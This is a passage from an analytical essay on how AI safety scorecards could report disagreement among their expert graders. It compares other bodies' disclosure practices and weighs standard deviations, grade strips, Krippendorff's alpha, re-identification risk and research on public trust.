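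| FOMC | 12 voting members | Yes | Votes, projections, transcripts | Votes at once, projections, transcripts after five years | On votes and transcripts, not projections | Statement and minutes |
| FDA panels | Outside experts | Yes, usually in public | Votes and spoken reasons | Both | Yes | Spoken reasons on the record |

Whether the older fields disclose more than the AI scorecards do depends on what counts as disclosure.

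Other fields often keep better records than AI safety scorecards do. Regulators make credit rating agencies store work papers and emails for years, and the NIH collects a score from every panel member who can vote. But those records are for supervisors and officials, and investors see less of the disagreement than readers of the Future of Life Institute's index do.

Other bodies describe agreement in words. The IPCC's "medium agreement" refers to agreement in the published research, not among the authors who assessed it. The International AI Safety Report has used "some experts", which doesn't specify how many.

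Five of the nine older bodies in the table publish individual opinions, but only ICLR, the FOMC and the FDA publish a score or vote for each person. A body's age doesn't explain the difference. Moody's has rated bonds for more than a century and keeps its votes secret, while ICLR first met in 2013 and publishes nearly everything. The three most open bodies also limit the harm openness might do. ICLR keeps its reviewers anonymous, the FDA has its advisers vote simultaneously, and the FOMC holds back its transcripts for five years. A scorecard could use any of these protections.

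### Six additions to a C

The two panels of seven from the opening example both gave a C, one nearly unanimously and the other with grades from F to A-. A publisher could add six things to that C:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graders | 7 | 7 |
| Median and range | C, from C- to C+ | C, from F to A- |
| Standard deviation | 0.17 | 1.3 |
| Strip of grades | C-, C, C, C, C, C, C+ | F, D, D+, C, B, B, A- |
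| Average with each reviewer left out in turn | 1.95 to 2.05 | 1.72 to 2.33 |
| Minority statement | None needed | One from each side |

The number of graders doesn't distinguish these panels, but readers need it to interpret the other figures. A standard deviation of 0.2 is much weaker evidence of agreement among two graders than among seven.

The median and range are easy to read, but the range depends on only two reviewers' grades. A panel that gave one F, five Cs and one A- would have the same median and range as Panel B, although five of its members gave the same grade. The standard deviations of the two panels differ only slightly (1.1 against 1.3). The strip, which lists the grades in order without names, shows the difference at a glance. It also takes up little space, since even 378 letter grades, the most that seven reviewers could give in the July 2026 index, fit on a page.

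Leaving out each reviewer in turn shows how much the result depends on any one of them. In Panel B, three of the seven omissions give a C-, three give a C and one gives a C+. The publisher should print these results as decimals, because a small change in the average can change the letter. Leaving out the reviewer who gave a C+ lowers Panel A's average only from 2.0 to 1.95, but that turns a C into a C- if each letter's value is the minimum average for that grade, as it appears to be in the Future of Life Institute's index.

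For a company's overall score, the publisher would drop the same reviewer from every domain and every company, because a severe grader lowers everybody's score. If Panel B's reviewers took the same positions in all six domains, the company's overall score would range from 1.72 to 2.33. If they split in only one domain and all gave a C in the other five, it would range from 1.95 to 2.06. The publisher could also count how often the ranking stays the same. Readers would learn a lot about the 0.01 gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud if they knew that Z.ai stayed ahead in, say, four of the seven trials.

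Panel B has no majority, so both sides need a statement. The lower graders might write: "Three of us gave little credit for the company's safety tests because no outsider has checked them. We would have given a C if the company had let an independent group repeat them." Those 33 words are enough to show that the dispute is about evidence. The Future of Life Institute lets reviewers briefly justify each grade, so its staff may already have much of the material for these statements.

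### One number for agreement

A publisher might prefer a single statistic for the whole index. Krippendorff's alpha is a common choice because it works with any number of reviewers and with grades that have an order. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If disagreement means the squared difference between two grades, and every reviewer grades every company, then Dₒ is the variance of the grades within each company, averaged over the companies, and Dₑ is the variance of all the grades pooled together. Alpha is 1 if reviewers always agree, and about 0 if two grades for the same company are no closer than two grades picked from the whole pool.

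Alpha therefore needs several companies. With only one, the pool is that company's own grades, so Dₒ equals Dₑ and alpha is 0. Panel A and Panel B would both score 0, and alpha would be undefined for a unanimous panel because the formula would divide zero by zero.

Two companies are not enough either if they have the same average grade. Suppose the same seven reviewers gave one company Panel A's grades and another Panel B's. Dₒ is (0.03 + 1.73)/2 = 0.88, Dₑ is 10.56/13 = 0.81, and alpha is about −0.08, which does not reflect that the reviewers were nearly unanimous about the first company.

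The same thing could happen among the leading AI companies. Suppose seven reviewers' overall scores for each company had a standard deviation of 0.5, an invented figure. With the nine overall scores from July 2026, alpha would be 0.71 for all nine companies but only 0.17 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the reviewers were equally consistent about every company. *krippendorffsalpha* (2021), a guide to software for calculating the statistic, labels values between 0.6 and 0.8 "substantial" agreement and values up to 0.2 "slight", but says the right threshold may depend on the context.

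With few reviewers, one changed grade can change alpha a lot. Suppose every reviewer gives three companies a B, a C and a D respectively, so alpha is 1. If one reviewer then raises the D to a C, alpha falls to 0.71 with two reviewers but only to 0.93 with seven.

*Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient* (2022) found that the usual estimate of alpha is too low, and that this bias grows as reviewers are added. The usual confidence intervals also missed the true value too often in smaller samples, and nine companies is a small sample. The paper offers a corrected estimate and an interval based on the jackknife, which repeats the calculation with a different part of the data left out each time. Intervals from repeated random resampling also worked well in simulations for *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, but those simulations used unordered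 categories rather than grades. A scorecard could reasonably report alpha with an interval in a methods appendix, though alpha doesn't show which company the reviewers disagreed about.

### Working out who gave the F

The most serious risk of disclosure is re-identification, where someone works out which named reviewer gave an anonymous grade. The Future of Life Institute publishes its reviewers' biographies and assigns them to domains by expertise, so an outsider may be able to narrow any one grade to far fewer than seven reviewers.

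Suppose three of seven named reviewers specialise in governance, only those three grade it, and one company's strip is B, C, F. An outsider who knows nothing else has a one-in-three chance of guessing who gave the F. Now suppose one of the three has publicly condemned the company, and the outsider thinks this person is six times as likely as either of the others to have given the F. The outsider's estimate of the probability that this person gave it is then 6/(6 + 1 + 1), or 75%. If all seven reviewers had graded governance, it would be 6/(6 + 6), or 50%.

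Replacing the strip with a standard deviation wouldn't hide individual grades in such a small group. The only three letter grades with an average of 1.67 and a standard deviation of 1.53 are B, C and F. The leave-one-out results also reveal individual grades. Panel B's seven grades add up to 14, and leaving out one reviewer gives an average of 1.72 for the other six, so that reviewer's grade was 14 − 6 × 1.72, or about 3.7, an A-.

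Fixed codes are riskier still. The July 2026 panel had one new member, Robert Trager of the University of Oxford. If the Institute had given each reviewer a fixed code, the only new code in that edition would have been Trager's, and readers could have looked up every grade attached to it.

Outsiders can also blame the wrong reviewer for a comment. The Institute gives every reviewer a summary of China's rules, so any of them could write a harsh comment that draws on Chinese law. A company might still suspect Yi Zeng, because he is a panelist who works in Beijing.

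A publisher can reduce these risks by leaving out codes, listing the grades in order of size, printing domain averages only as letters, and withholding the strip and the standard deviation when fewer than five people graded a domain. For those smaller groups, it could disclose only whether all the grades were within one letter of each other. Leaving out the decimals, as the Institute did in July 2026, hides how close a company came to the next grade but would also make a standard deviation safer to publish.

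These measures don't remove the risk. With five graders in the governance example, the outsider's suspicion would still be 60% likely to be right. Before reviewers start, the publisher should therefore tell them exactly what it will print. The Institute promised its past panels confidentiality, so it would need their consent to publish old strips.

### What companies might do with the grades

A company that knows how its reviewers split has more reason to pressure them. If it persuaded the reviewer who gave Panel B's F to give a B, the average would rise by 0.43 and the company would get a C+. Publishing the median instead wouldn't prevent this, because Panel B has so few grades in the middle that the same change would move its median from a C to a B.

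Companies can already try to influence the Institute's reviewers, whose names are public. A company could learn from an anonymous strip how much one reviewer's grade affected its result, but not whom to approach, unless it could work out whose grade it was. The publisher could limit this pressure to the next edition by releasing the strip only after the grades are final, or it could wait longer, say two years. Readers would not have the detail when they most wanted it, but researchers could still check how consistent the panel had been. In the meantime, a standard deviation published immediately would show readers how much the reviewers disagreed.

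Companies could also quote only their most favourable reviewer. Panel B's company might advertise that a leading expert had given it an A-, and a rival or critic could quote only the F. The best defence is to print all the grades together, so that anyone who checks the A- also finds the F. A range offers some protection because it includes both extremes. A standard deviation gives neither side a best or worst grade to quote.

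Average grades don't prevent selective quotation either. The Institute quotes reviewers without giving their grades, so a company can already repeat a favourable remark from a reviewer who gave it a D.

### Whether readers lose trust

Publishers may also fear that readers will take disagreement as a sign that the experts are incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar fear about official statistics in five experiments with 5,780 people in total.

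In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". People then rated their trust from 1 to 7:

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
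| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal caution | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The verbal caution clearly reduced trust, while the range made no statistically significant difference. Across the four online experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and trust in the source by a negligible 0.03. A verbal caution lowered them by 0.55 and 0.21. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 people read a live BBC News article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to a rate of 3.9% made the figure seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust in it or in the statisticians.

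In their third experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that a range without a central estimate reduced trust in the number, while a range with one did not. This favours publishing "C, from F to A-" rather than "F to A-". In their second experiment, people thought a figure was about equally uncertain whether its range was narrow or wide. Readers may therefore not realise that a standard deviation of 1.3 is large unless the publisher adds a note such as "the widest split among this year's 54 grades".

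Later research mostly supports the finding about trust in the source. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues gave 10,519 people statistics about COVID-19 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source. Dries, Schneider and colleagues combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source (*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, 2026). Of those studies, 23 showed no effect in either direction.

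But a range of expert grades, unlike a range around an unemployment figure, shows that people disagree. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. Most of the harmful effects came from experiments that showed disagreement or conflict, while numerical ranges and probabilities had no harmful effects. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found a smaller contrast. Across 43 articles, disagreement lowered support for the message by 0.12 standard deviations and numerical uncertainty by 0.15, and neither affected credibility. Disagreement may therefore make a message somewhat less persuasive without making readers distrust the people behind it.

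### What a split vote does to public support

Votruba and Kwan (2015), in *Disagreeing on Whether Agreement Is Persuasive*, tested the effect of showing readers a vote count, which is close to what a strip of grades would show. In a pilot study, 224 students read a health panel's advice to drink fewer sugary drinks. They rated its persuasiveness at 4.33 out of 7 when all ten experts had voted for it, and 3.93 when only six had.

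The main study was about a more divisive policy. It asked 287 Americans to imagine that a ten-member state legislature had consulted experts and then voted to join an optional part of the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Participants rated their support for the decision from 1 to 7:

| What participants knew about the members | 9 of 10 in favour | 6 of 10 in favour |
|---|---|---|
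| Five Democrats and five Republicans | 5.33 | 4.71 |
| Nothing | 4.47 | 4.79 |

When participants knew that the legislature was balanced, the closer vote lowered support by 0.62 points, or a little under 0.4 standard deviations. When they knew nothing about its members, the difference was not statistically significant. Those participants assumed that a legislature voting 9–1 for the policy had more Democrats than one voting 6–4, so they may have attributed the large majority to party loyalty.

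The study had few Republican participants, and its voters were legislators, not experts grading companies. It still suggests that a scorecard gains little from apparent unanimity if readers think the publisher chose reviewers who already agreed. Seven low grades may not impress someone who expects AI safety researchers to be hard on companies. Visible disagreement among the reviewers, with a clear account of how the publisher chose them, could make the result more believable to that reader.

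Readers may also assume agreement where a publisher says nothing. *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (Aklin and Urpelainen, 2014) reports a survey experiment with 1,000 Americans. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about the scientific debate, and even modest dissent reduced it. *The gateway (mis)belief model* (Logemann, Rode and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling people that 80% of scientists agreed instead of 98%. Gustafson and Rice add that in this research, stronger agreement raised support only among people who already trusted scientists.

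A scorecard that publishes only an average probably benefits from the same assumption. Readers who learned about Panel B's split would rightly trust its C less, so the publisher would lose some trust by correcting a mistaken impression. Publishing the actual grades also makes disagreement harder to exaggerate. In one of Logemann and colleagues' experiments, with 755 people, false claims of scientific dissent on climate change lowered support for action from 5.44 to 5.24 out of 7.

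Readers also judge dissent by who is dissenting, which anonymity makes difficult. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, people trusted a scientist's claim more when the person disputing it worked in an unrelated field (average rating 6.54, against 5.83 when the critic was a specialist). A critic's conflict of interest had a smaller effect. Only people with greater scientific literacy took the critic's expertise or conflict of interest into account. A minority statement would therefore be more useful if it gave the dissenter's field, but on a panel of seven the field may identify the person.

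### Which options survive

| | Re-identification | Pressure from companies | Quoting the kindest reviewer | Spread taken for ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of graders | Little risk alone | Little risk | Nothing to quote | Little risk |
| Median and range | Exposes the extremes | Some risk | Prints the top grade, but also the lowest | Small effect if the median comes first |
| Standard deviation | Low risk with five or more graders | Low risk | Nothing to quote | Needs a plain explanation |
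| Strip of grades | High risk on small or specialised panels | Lower if released late | Prints every other grade too | Shows where most grades lie |
| Leave-one-out range | Reveals the extremes by arithmetic | Shows what one reviewer is worth | Top grade can be calculated | Shows whether the result is stable |
| Minority statement | High risk from style and expertise | High risk if readers guess the author | Gives the other side's case | Best protection, because it gives reasons |
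| Krippendorff's alpha | Little risk | Little risk | Nothing to quote | Can look poor when companies are close |

Publishing the number of graders and the standard deviation is the option least vulnerable to the four objections, provided enough people graded the domain. It also takes little extra work, since a publisher that calculates averages already has the grades. But these figures don't show why reviewers disagreed, and the options that explain this best are also the most likely to reveal a reviewer's identity.

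A publisher could therefore print the two safe figures, the number of graders and the standard deviation, beside every grade, and publish statements of reviewers' reasons only for the widest splits, for example where the standard deviation is above 1. Staff could write each statement from several reviewers' comments, to hide individual styles, and let those reviewers approve the wording. A lone dissenter would have to choose between publishing a reason and staying harder to identify. Panel B's entry would then read "C, seven graders, standard deviation 1.3", followed by two short paragraphs on why three reviewers would have given the company at least a B and three others no more than a D+.
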